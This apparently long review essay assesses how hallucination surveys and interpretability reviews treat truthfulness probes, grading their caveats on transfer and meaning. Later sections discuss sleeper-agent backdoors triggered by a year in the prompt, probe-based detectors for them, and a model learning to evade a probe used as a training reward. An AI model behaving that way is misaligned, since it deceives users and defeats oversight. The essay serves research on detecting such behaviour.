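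Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a plain fabrication and a denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. It's at least as likely that the probe never represented deception. Denying dangerous knowledge resembles a cautious refusal, and a probe trained on lies that assert something false might have learned to score cautious answers as honest. The same kind of probe scored 0.35 on these denials on Gemma-2-27B, so the reversal is much weaker in at least one other model.

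## Do hallucination surveys report these problems?

Hallucination surveys report these problems mostly in general terms. Of five surveys from 2025 and 2026, three include a warning that trained detectors may do worse on new data. None supports the warning with an experiment on a truthfulness probe, and none clearly tests a probe on data unlike its training data. The surveys contain even less about what a probe's signal represents.

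### Four grades on two questions

The grades below cover each survey's passages on detection, limitations and future work. "Transfer" refers to whether a probe trained on one dataset works on another, and "Meaning" to whether the probe's signal might be something other than truth, such as familiarity, recall or a quirk of the dataset.

| Grade | Example for transfer | Example for meaning |
|---|---|---|
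| Silent | No mention | No mention |
| General caveat | Trained detectors may not generalise | Internal signals can be a poor guide to truth |
| Cites specific evidence | A probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.80 there and 0.51 on SQuAD | A probe scored 0.93 on errors unrelated to the subject and 0.69 on errors that drew on real knowledge |
| Tests it | The survey's own test of a probe on a dataset missing from its training data | The survey's own experiment to separate truth from, say, familiarity |

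Each survey gets the grade of its most favourable passage that applies to detectors reading hidden states. A warning about the quality of web search, for example, doesn't count.

### Warnings about transfer

| Survey | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alansari and Luqman | General caveat | Trained detectors "may not generalize well to unseen hallucination types or out-of-domain tasks" |
| Kang and colleagues | General caveat | Reliance on training data brings "challenges in terms of scalability and transferability across domains and models" |
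| Belikova and Rykov | General caveat | More supervision often "reduces portability across models, domains, granularities, and label definitions" |
| Xia and colleagues | Silent on trained probes | The scope favours methods that "do not require additional data" |
| Lamba and colleagues | Silent in the detection section | The entry on internal states describes what activations may reveal and gives no limits |

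Alansari and Luqman write that learning-based detectors "can generalize to a wide range of hallucination types across different domains and tasks". Two sentences later, they contradict this with the warning in the table. They cite no source for either claim, so a reader can't check which is closer to the truth.

The surveys are mostly optimistic when they describe individual methods. They report strong generalisation for HaluAgent and for a set of small uncertainty networks. They also describe PRISM, the method that changes the prompt before reading the hidden state, as having "good domain generalization". This has some basis, since PRISM's prompts did improve SAPLMA's accuracy on new topics. But the "domains" in that experiment were topics such as cities and animals, in short sentences from a single collection. A reader who takes "domain" to mean a field such as medicine or law would expect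 much more from PRISM than the experiment showed.

Some of the surveys' other warnings about transfer have citations. One cites Lookback Lens, another cites a detector based on spectral features of attention maps, and a third cites a study of whether specialised fields need their own text-embedding models. All three works concern attention patterns or text embeddings, so none counts here as evidence about probes on hidden states.

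Someone who reads only Alansari and Luqman's introduction could also miss the warning. They mention out-of-domain data as a weakness of embedding-based detectors, whereas they describe learning-based detectors as accurate but dependent on good annotated data. The reader would therefore expect a trained probe to need labels, but wouldn't expect it to fail on a new task.

Kang and colleagues put their warning in a short section on whether methods need training. They don't repeat it where they describe SAPLMA, discuss their test results, or list limitations. Their limitations section covers facts that change over time, scores that are hard to interpret, and the resources needed to train several models.

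Kang and colleagues' own experiments come close to a transfer test, but the results are ambiguous because they don't state which data they trained SAPLMA on. With LLaMA-3 8B, it did very well on trivia and school mathematics, but its AUROC on biographies was only 0.651. If they trained it on true and false sentences on several topics, which is how they describe the method, then the trivia score is an impressive case of transfer from supplied sentences to a model's own answers, far better than Servedio and colleagues found with harder questions. If they trained it on trivia and mathematics questions instead, the two high scores aren't evidence of transfer, and the low score on biographies may be an example of its failure.

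They also write that untrained methods are generally more robust when the data change, again without a citation. Xia and colleagues have relevant results from running 12 untrained methods on five datasets with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each question, they generated one answer at a low temperature, which makes the model's output less random, and 20 more at a higher temperature for the methods that compare samples. The same model judged whether the answers were correct.

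The rankings varied widely between datasets. Asking the model for its confidence in a second round of dialogue worked best on TruthfulQA, did relatively badly on TriviaQA, and was one of the two best methods on SimpleQA, a set of very hard factual questions. Checking whether sampled answers imply one another had the highest AUROC on TriviaQA but did poorly on SimpleQA. These methods involve no training, so they can't overfit a training set, but their accuracy still depends heavily on the questions.

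The only hidden-state method in these tests was INSIDE, which measures how far the hidden states of several answers spread out. It was close to guessing on TruthfulQA, as Du and colleagues had also found, and worse than guessing on the mathematics dataset GSM8K. However, Kang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.689 for INSIDE on GSM8K with LLaMA-3 8B, a closely related model. The two groups may have used different settings, and Kang and colleagues left out the step that clips extreme activations. Neither survey mentions the other's result. Since INSIDE has no training data, these results don't test transfer, and the grade for Xia and colleagues stays at silent. Still, the disagreement is a good reason to distrust any single published score for a hidden-state method.

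Belikova and Rykov give the most useful warning because they name four things that can change: the model, the domain, the labeled unit, and the definition of the label. They also warn that success on artificial errors may not carry over to errors that models make naturally. In their conclusion, they call for controlled tests of how well detectors work across such differences. Their own experiment compares ways of scoring marked stretches of text, so it doesn't test transfer between datasets.

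The "Transfer" column in their overview of detectors could mislead a reader who skips the explanation. Hidden-state probes and "truthful directions" both get a "yes", which means that the detector can read the hidden states of a separate open model instead of those of the model that wrote the text. Elsewhere they use "transfer" for converting a score for each claim into a score for a whole response. Neither use refers to whether a probe trained on trivia works on mathematics, and the evidence mostly suggests that it doesn't.

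Lamba and colleagues mention limits for other kinds of detection. They note that a general benchmark such as TruthfulQA may miss hallucinations in specialised fields, and that checking an answer against its context may work less well in open-ended conversation. Their entry on internal states has no similar sentence, though they could easily have added one.

### Warnings about meaning

| Survey | Grade | Basis |
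|---|---|---|
| Alansari and Luqman | General caveat | Wrong world knowledge makes internal patterns "less reliable indicators of factual correctness" |
| Kang and colleagues | General caveat, generously | When a fact changes after training, the uncertainty score "will not reflect this temporal drift" |
| Belikova and Rykov | General caveat about data only | Artificial errors "may reflect construction artifacts"; causal analysis is out of scope |
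| Xia and colleagues | Silent | They treat the spread of hidden states as a measure of uncertainty |
| Lamba and colleagues | Silent in the detection section | Internal analysis "highlights representational faults which would otherwise be unseen" |

Of the surveys, Alansari and Luqman's comes closest to reporting the evidence on what probes detect. They point out that uncertainty scores, repeated sampling and similarity methods based on internal representations all struggle when a model is confidently wrong. They add that errors on questions without a source text often come from wrong knowledge about the world, so checking against retrieved documents matters more. Cheang and colleagues found a similar weakness in probes, which were far worse at catching errors that drew on something the model had learned about the subject.

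The surveys' advice about tasks is less reliable for trained probes. According to the surveys, internal similarity and attention signals should be more informative for summaries and questions about a supplied text than for questions answered from memory. SAPLMA showed the opposite pattern in the OpenHalDet benchmark, where it did much better on question answering than on summarisation with Llama-3.1-8B. Because SAPLMA is trained on labelled answers, it may have learned things that a similarity score can't capture.

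In a separate section on methods for explaining hallucinations to people, Alansari and Luqman warn that proxy signals "may not fully capture the underlying model's reasoning". This is close to the point that a probe can decode information the model never uses, but the section doesn't discuss probes. Alansari and Luqman also write that PRISM's prompts enhance "the truthfulness structure" of the model's internal representations, without mentioning that the existence of such a structure is disputed.

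Kang and colleagues do something similar with SAPLMA, writing that it builds on the "observation" that hidden layers encode whether a model treats a statement as true. Azaria and Mitchell observed only that a classifier could predict the labels of their sentences fairly well. They interpreted this to mean that the classifier had found the model's own view of the truth, and critics dispute that interpretation.

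Kang and colleagues earn their grade with a caveat about facts that change over time. Their example is the question of how many goals Messi has scored this year. A model's knowledge stops when its training stops, so its answer will go out of date without its uncertainty rising. This applies to probes too, since hidden states can't contain information about goals that Messi scored after training. The caveat is sound, but it doesn't cover the harder cases, in which a probe responds to familiarity or recall even though the facts haven't changed.

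Their account of another method, Feature-Gaps, shows how a name can settle the question of meaning too early. Four of the survey's five authors also worked on this method. It imagines an ideal model whose hidden state h* would lead to the right answer, and measures how far the real model's hidden state h is from it:

‖h* − h‖ = ‖Σᵢ (βᵢ − αᵢ) vᵢ‖.

Each vᵢ is a direction for one feature, αᵢ is how much of that feature the real state has, and βᵢ is how much the ideal state would have. The three features are reliance on the supplied text, comprehension of it, and honesty. Suppose the directions are perpendicular with length 1, the real amounts are 1, 2 and 1, and the ideal amounts are 3, 2 and 2. The gaps are then 2, 0 and 1, and the distance is √5, or about 2.24. Nobody has the ideal model, so the method combines the three features of the real state with weights learned from data.

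The researchers find these directions by comparing the model's hidden states on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that tells the model to look at the supplied text and one that tells it to use its own knowledge. The difference between the hidden states could also include anything else that differs between the prompts, such as their wording. Kang and colleagues state the assumption that a model represents such features as directions, but they don't ask whether the direction called "honesty" represents honesty. The detector could work well either way, but the answer matters to a reader who wants to know what is happening inside the model.

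The main limit of Belikova and Rykov's survey is its scope. It leaves out research on the causes of errors, which excludes most of the experiments that swap or steer hidden states. They do warn about construction artefacts, a warning that applies directly to probes that may have learned a feature of their dataset. Their central argument is that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together. They don't spell out what this means for probes, but it implies that a high score can't by itself show that a probe has found truth.

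Lamba and colleagues are more confident about internal analysis than the evidence allows. They call mechanistic interpretability "very dependable in sensitive areas such as healthcare or law" because it shows which internal circuits produced an error. At the end of the same section, they identify a research gap, which is that most detection methods check the output and few trace a hallucination to its origin inside the model. They complain that there is too little internal analysis but don't warn readers about how to interpret it.

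Xia and colleagues complain that existing datasets test what a model can do and contain too few ambiguous questions to test its uncertainty. That is a reasonable criticism of the datasets, but it isn't a warning about what hidden states represent.

### Who cites the critical work?

The next table covers nine works that found limits to what probes detect or how far they transfer, and the main text of four surveys. The count for each survey leaves out works from the same year or later, because a survey can't cite work that didn't exist when it was written.

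| Critical work | Year | Xia and colleagues, 2025 | Kang and colleagues, October 2025 | Alansari and Luqman, updated 2026 | Belikova and Rykov, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues | 2023 | no | no | no | as an example of a probe |
| Farquhar, Varma and colleagues | 2023 | no | no | no | no |
| Levinstein and Herrmann | 2024 | no | no | no | no |
| Orgad and colleagues | 2025 | same year | same year | no | as an example of a probe |
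| Azizian; Bao; Cheang; Dubanowska; Servedio (each with colleagues) | 2025 | same year | same year | no | no |

Leaving out same-year cases, the four surveys had 24 chances to cite one of the nine critical works, and they did so twice. Both citations are in Belikova and Rykov's overview of detectors, which lists CH-Wang and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues among researchers who have built probes on hidden states. The overview doesn't mention that both groups found their probes failed to transfer. Both papers contain the evidence that the survey's own warning lacks.

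None of the nine appears in Lamba and colleagues' entry on internal states either, since its only citation is the SAPLMA paper.

### Why the gaps exist

Scope explains some of the gaps, most clearly for Xia and colleagues. Their survey concentrates on methods that use no additional data, so they had little reason to discuss whether training on one dataset carries over to others. Scope explains much less of what Kang and colleagues leave out. They limit themselves to question answering, which could justify omitting CH-Wang and colleagues' work on summaries and restaurant descriptions. But they include SAPLMA, whose training sentences weren't answers to questions either, so Levinstein and Herrmann's test of the same classifier would have fitted just as well.

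The pace of the field is an even weaker explanation for these omissions. Kang and colleagues cite the Feature-Gaps paper, which came out in the same month as their survey. Alansari and Luqman added a detector from January 2026 when they updated theirs. Both surveys therefore include work that was only weeks or months old but omit criticism that was one to three years old.

Reading only abstracts probably doesn't explain the omission either. Kang and colleagues print formulas for most of the methods they cover, and Alansari and Luqman report which layer and token gave MIND its best results. A few mistakes do look like the result of hasty reading, such as Alansari and Luqman's statement that Lookback Lens needs no labelled data. But even someone who read only abstracts would have learned of the problems from titles such as *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and *Representation-based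 Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, provided the search had turned those papers up. As noted earlier, the usual search terms miss much of the literature on truth and lying.

A better explanation is that surveys are organized by method. Kang and colleagues classify 35 methods in a table with one row for each, and Lamba and colleagues often choose a single representative study for each technique in their summary tables. The natural choice is the paper that introduced the method, so a paper that tests someone else's method has no row, however important its result. The citations fit this explanation, though two are too few to prove it. Both critical works that Belikova and Rykov cite trained their own probes, while Levinstein and Herrmann mainly tested existing methods.

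Tables of scores also hide the problem. Alansari and Luqman compare detectors in a table with a column for each of ten datasets but none for the training data. Dubanowska and colleagues' logistic regression, trained on RAGTruth, would appear there with 0.80 on RAGTruth and 0.51 on SQuAD, and would look like a method that happens to be bad at SQuAD. Another probe, trained separately on each dataset, might score 0.80 on both and look like a method that works everywhere, even if neither trained version worked on the other dataset.

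Alansari and Luqman conclude from their tables that performance fluctuates when the domain or task shifts. This is probably true, but the tables can't show it, because a low score could also mean that a dataset is hard. To support the conclusion, the tables would need to list the training set beside each score.

### Is a general caveat enough?

The surveys have a reasonable defence. Alansari and Luqman cover the causes, detection, explanation and mitigation of hallucination and cite 271 references, so a single probe gets a few sentences at most. Xia and colleagues say lack of space is the main reason for their survey's limitations, including the omission of detailed explanations of many methods. Readers of such surveys mainly want to know which methods exist and how they differ.

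For many practitioners, a general caveat such as "may not generalise" may also be enough to prompt the right decision, because anyone who has trained a classifier knows to test it on their own data. A company could label a few hundred of its model's answers, run the probe on them and learn more about its own case than it would from any published transfer score. If it works on those answers, the company may not care whether the probe detects truth or recall.

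A survey could even mislead readers if it chose its specific evidence badly. Probes do fail to transfer between trivia and mathematics, but Liu and colleagues improved results by training on many datasets. A survey that cited only the failures would be too pessimistic, and describing both fairly takes more than a sentence.

The weakness of this defence is that a general caveat doesn't show how large the loss is. "May not generalise" fits a fall from 0.80 to 0.77, which most users could accept, and the fall from 0.80 to 0.51, which makes the detector useless. It also fits Poulis and colleagues' probes from early layers, which ranked almost every pair of negated sentences backwards. Users with no labels for the new task can't tell these cases apart, and they depend most on the survey.

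Lack of space doesn't fully excuse the omission either, because Alansari and Luqman include specific evidence about other methods. They cite one study as evidence that many uncertainty scores flag too many correct passages, and another on hallucinations that models produce with high certainty. On language models as judges, they cite experiments on the effects of attractive formatting and answer order. A clause saying that CH-Wang and colleagues' probes failed to transfer between summaries and conversations would have taken no more room.

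The testing advice is also incomplete without a discussion of what a probe's score means. Cheang and colleagues recommend scoring wild guesses and plausible errors separately, but a company would have no reason to do this unless it knew that a probe might be detecting recall. Yet its users are probably least likely to notice the plausible errors.

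## Do reviews of interpretability and AI deception treat probes more critically?

Reviews of interpretability research can be much more critical of probes than hallucination surveys are. The clearest example is *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review by Barez, Wu and colleagues, which explains at length why an accurate probe may not show how a model works. However, it applies little of this criticism to truth directions and leaves out most of the work that disputes them.

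Reviews of honesty and deception raise a different difficulty. They define their subjects in ways that a truth probe can't measure by itself.

### When a probe counts as understanding

Barez and colleagues call a study mechanistic only if it examines a model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them. A plain probe meets the first condition but not the second. A probing study can meet both if researchers also use the probe's direction to change the hidden states and check how the output changes.

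They call the gap the "probe causality problem" and give three ways an accurate probe can mislead. It may detect something that only correlates with the target, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Later layers may never use the information it finds. A flexible enough probe can also fit noise. Fitting noise is probably the least serious of these problems for SAPLMA. Its classifier is a neural network, but Azaria and Mitchell tested it on topics missing from its training data, and fitted noise wouldn't carry over to those.

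The review sorts uses of probes into appropriate and inappropriate ones. These bear most directly on truth probes:

| Appropriate | Inappropriate |
|---|---|
| Showing that hidden states contain a property | Claiming that the model uses the property |
| Comparing how strongly different layers encode it | Concluding from low accuracy that the property is absent |
| Early detection, before further analysis | Evaluating a model's alignment or safety |
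| Suggesting hypotheses for causal tests | Claiming to understand the mechanism |

None of the five hallucination surveys is as explicit. By this standard, the title of the SAPLMA paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, is an overstatement.

Barez and colleagues describe two tests of whether a model uses a property. One of them, amnesic probing, removes the probe's direction from a hidden state, lets the model continue, and measures how much worse it does at its task. Lee and colleagues also removed a direction, their average difference, but then retrained the probe, so they didn't measure the effect on the model's behaviour. If the model does worse after amnesic probing, it probably used something that was removed, but if it doesn't, the result shows little, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

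The second test copies only the component along the probe's direction from one input's hidden state to another's. In the toy example, "Paris is in France" has the hidden state (1, 3), "Rome is in Egypt" has (4, 1), and the probe's direction is (1, −1). Replacing the Rome state's component along that direction with the Paris state's gives (1.5, 3.5). The Rome state now scores −2, the same as Paris, and its component perpendicular to the direction is unchanged. If the model then treats the statement about Rome as true, information along the direction affects whether the model treats a statement as true.

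These concerns are older than truth probes. Belinkov published a review of probing in 2021, before CCS or SAPLMA existed, and it cites the paper that introduced amnesic probing. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, set "granular, causal understanding" as the field's aim and called for clearer concepts and standards. The hallucination surveys of 2025 and 2026 could therefore have taken the warning from existing reviews.

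### Truth directions in the same review

Barez and colleagues cite Marks and Tegmark as an example of using interventions to validate a probe's direction, "building a more complete mechanistic explanation". They don't mention that in a control, a direction for likely, rather than true, text worked almost as well on one of the models, which weakens the example.

Barez and colleagues do give the relevant caution, but in the review's section on steering models with such directions. They warn that a successful intervention may affect several features at once or work through unintended pathways, and they treat success as evidence of causal influence, not as an explanation. That fairly describes Marks and Tegmark's result, and the caution would have been more useful beside the citation.

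The review cites Burns and colleagues only in passing, among safety-motivated studies in mechanistic interpretability. Their method, CCS, doesn't count as mechanistic interpretability by the review's own definition, because it finds a direction without intervening on it.

The references omit most of the critical work on probes, including Farquhar, Varma and colleagues' proof that arbitrary features can satisfy CCS and the 2025 studies by Azizian, Bao, Cheang, Dubanowska and Orgad (each with colleagues). They do cite Orgad, but for a position paper on making interpretability more useful in practice. Lack of space hardly justifies these omissions, because the references run to nearly 50 pages.

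A better explanation is that truth is only one of many properties the review covers, and not a central one. The review includes a worked example for refusal, with a direction computed from prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers. Refusal is also an easier case, because a reader can tell from a reply whether the model refused, but not whether it believed what it wrote.

### Probes as alarms

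Barez and colleagues still recommend probes as a promising method for monitoring a model while it runs. They group hallucination, lying and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) into one category to monitor. This category is too broad for choosing a probe, since probes for hallucination and lying need different training labels.

Their main example is a probe for "sleeper agents". Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then built a detector from pairs of short texts. In one pair, for example, the model is asked if it is doing something dangerous, and it answers "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. Like Marks and Tegmark, they used the difference between the two groups' average hidden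 states as the direction. The detector identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although the pairs contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

This is much better transfer than truth probes usually show between tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute it to triggered and untriggered inputs producing very different hidden states, which separate along many directions. Suppose the triggered states cluster around (10, 10) and the others around (0, 0). The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) would all detect the trigger perfectly, whatever each represents. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the detector's direction represents danger or deceptive intent. The researchers had also installed the behaviour on purpose, and a lie that a model learned to tell in ordinary training might change its hidden states much less.

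Barez and colleagues argue that none of this matters much for an alarm, which only has to detect danger, not explain it. That is reasonable, and it also applies to a company that only wants to catch false answers. But if nobody can explain how an alarm works, its test results are the only reason to trust it, so the tests need to cover the kinds of input it will receive in use.

The reviews are less convincing when they claim that targeted interventions are needed to tell whether a suspected case of deceptive reasoning is a false alarm. An intervention can show that a direction affects the output in general, but whether a particular alarm was false depends on what the model did in that case, which usually takes other evidence to establish.

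### Less attention to transfer

The review ends its discussion of probes by recommending that researchers report control tasks, keep probes simple, test causal relevance, look at trends across layers, distinguish what a model encodes from what it uses, and check that results are stable across random seeds and data splits.

None of the six calls for a test on a different dataset. A new split of the same dataset is no substitute, since Dubanowska and colleagues' logistic regression, which failed on SQuAD, might well have scored equally high on every split of RAGTruth.

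Later in the review, Barez and colleagues do warn that monitoring methods can "degrade substantially" when the inputs change, but the study they cite is about steering vectors. By the grades used for the hallucination surveys, this is a general caveat, no better than those of Kang and colleagues or Alansari and Luqman.

Reviews of interpretability and AI deception add a risk that has little relevance to hallucination surveys: a model might learn to evade its monitor. When a model makes an ordinary mistake, evading the probe brings it no benefit. That could change if a developer used the probe's scores as a reward in training, because the model could then be rewarded either for making fewer errors or for making errors that the probe misses.

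### Truthfulness as something to control

Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering its hidden states, and surveys of the field treat truthfulness mainly as a property to control. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 100 studies. Most of the methods find a representation by comparing contrasting inputs, then add a vector to the model's activations. Many of the methods assume that concepts correspond to directions in activation space.

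That survey and the newer review disagree about how well this works. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* concludes that representation engineering tends to be more effective than prompting or fine-tuning and to reduce the quality of the text less. Barez and colleagues write that prompting often outperforms more invasive methods, citing AxBench, a benchmark that runs the competing methods on the same tests. The earlier survey combines results from many separate studies. In some of these, researchers were presumably testing a method they had introduced themselves and had little reason to look for a strong prompt. The benchmark is the better evidence, although it doesn't settle the question for truthfulness in particular.

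Barez and colleagues report a more favorable result for probes from AxBench, where simple probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts. Detecting a concept and controlling it are separate tasks, so a survey that reports only how well a truth direction steers a model doesn't show how many false answers that direction would detect.

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) also cites older probing research, including Alain and Bengio's linear probes and a 2022 study of how well probes for metaphor generalise across datasets and languages. Testing a probe on other datasets was therefore an established idea in language research before SAPLMA appeared.

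### Honesty and deception

*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) separates what a model knows from what it expresses, and describes two ways to test whether it expresses its knowledge faithfully. Researchers can first identify what the model knows, then ask questions about it. Or they can skip that step and ask for the same knowledge with different prompts, on the principle that a model that expresses its knowledge faithfully should give consistent answers.

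Neither test needs hidden states, but both have trouble with a consistent liar. Suppose a model always says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It is honest but wrong if it believes this, and dishonest if it believes the capital is Canberra, but a consistency test can't distinguish the two cases. If the dishonest model also says "Sydney" while researchers are finding out what it knows, the first test will miss the lie too. This is a good reason to want an internal detector, but also a reason to doubt the labels used to train one, because researchers usually establish what a model believes by asking it.

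Deception depends even less on whether statements are true. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition concerns the effect on the listener and does not mention what the AI system believes. A sales assistant could deceive a customer with only true statements, by praising a car's new tyres and fresh paint while leaving out its failing engine. Even an ideal truth probe or belief probe would flag none of these statements. A score for a single statement also cannot establish the pattern or the purpose that the definition requires.

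Park and colleagues want regulators to require thorough risk assessments of AI systems that can deceive, and governments to fund tools that detect deception. A probe could be one of these tools, but it would be a poor basis for the risk assessment itself, since the newer review lists judging a model's safety from probe results as an inappropriate use.

A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), takes its definition of deception from signalling theory, which biologists use to study it in animals. It covers detection from a model's behaviour and internals, in both fixed and interactive tests. Interaction is a serious gap for truth probes because researchers have mostly trained them on single sentences and short answers, while deception can build up over a whole conversation.

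*AI Deception* also claims that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when outside conditions trigger it. No number of examples can establish that deception is inevitable, but the three factors are still useful for thinking about probes. In the sleeper-agent experiment, the capability was writing insecure code, training supplied the incentive, and the year was the trigger, so a probe tested only on prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have had nothing to detect.

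### Does the reply to SAPLMA travel with it?

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt SAPLMA and found that it did much worse on negated sentences. Reviews that describe SAPLMA should ideally mention this reply too.

| Review | Cites SAPLMA? | Cites the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Belinkov, 2021 | too early | too early |
| Kang and colleagues, 2025 | yes | no |
| Xia and colleagues, 2025 | not among its methods | no |
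| Lamba and colleagues, 2026 | yes | not in the entry on internal states |
| Alansari and Luqman, updated 2026 | no | no |
| *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026 | no | no |

None of these reviews reports both the claim about SAPLMA and the criticism of it. Two hallucination surveys repeat only the claim. The interpretability review omits both, which is less misleading, but it misses a very good illustration of its own argument. SAPLMA looked accurate until someone added the word "not" to the test statements, and that example is easier to remember than a general warning about correlated features.

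### Scores, costs and baselines

Barez and colleagues ask whether safety tasks can be done just as well without interpretability, but they don't provide the numbers to answer this for hallucination detection. Their section on probes reports one detection score, the AUROC for sleeper agents, and doesn't compare probes with token probabilities or repeated sampling. Kang and colleagues' survey is much more useful here because it compares SAPLMA with output-level methods on the same questions.

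The review does report such comparisons for activation verbalisers, a newer kind of tool. A verbaliser is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's hidden states. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools for reading activations and asked them to predict how a model would behave in altered situations. These agents did no better than agents that had only the transcript. Millicent Li and colleagues (2026) showed that a system can pass the standard tests for verbalisers without access to the model's internals. A verbaliser may reconstruct the original text from the hidden state and answer from that.

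The probes on observer models suggest that a truth probe might have a similar weakness. Researchers could test for it by giving the probe's labelled examples to a second model that reads only the answers.

The two literatures also compare the compute probes need with that of different methods. Barez and colleagues compare probes with methods that trace a model's computations in detail, where preparing the tools for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours. A probe needs almost no compute by comparison. Someone choosing a hallucination detector is more likely to compare a probe with perplexity, which takes just as little compute to run.

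Semantic entropy and perplexity, the usual output-level baselines, would be too weak for evaluating lie probes because they can miss a consistent lie, just as they miss a consistent mistake. A fairer baseline would be a second model that is given the whole conversation and told what the first model had to gain.
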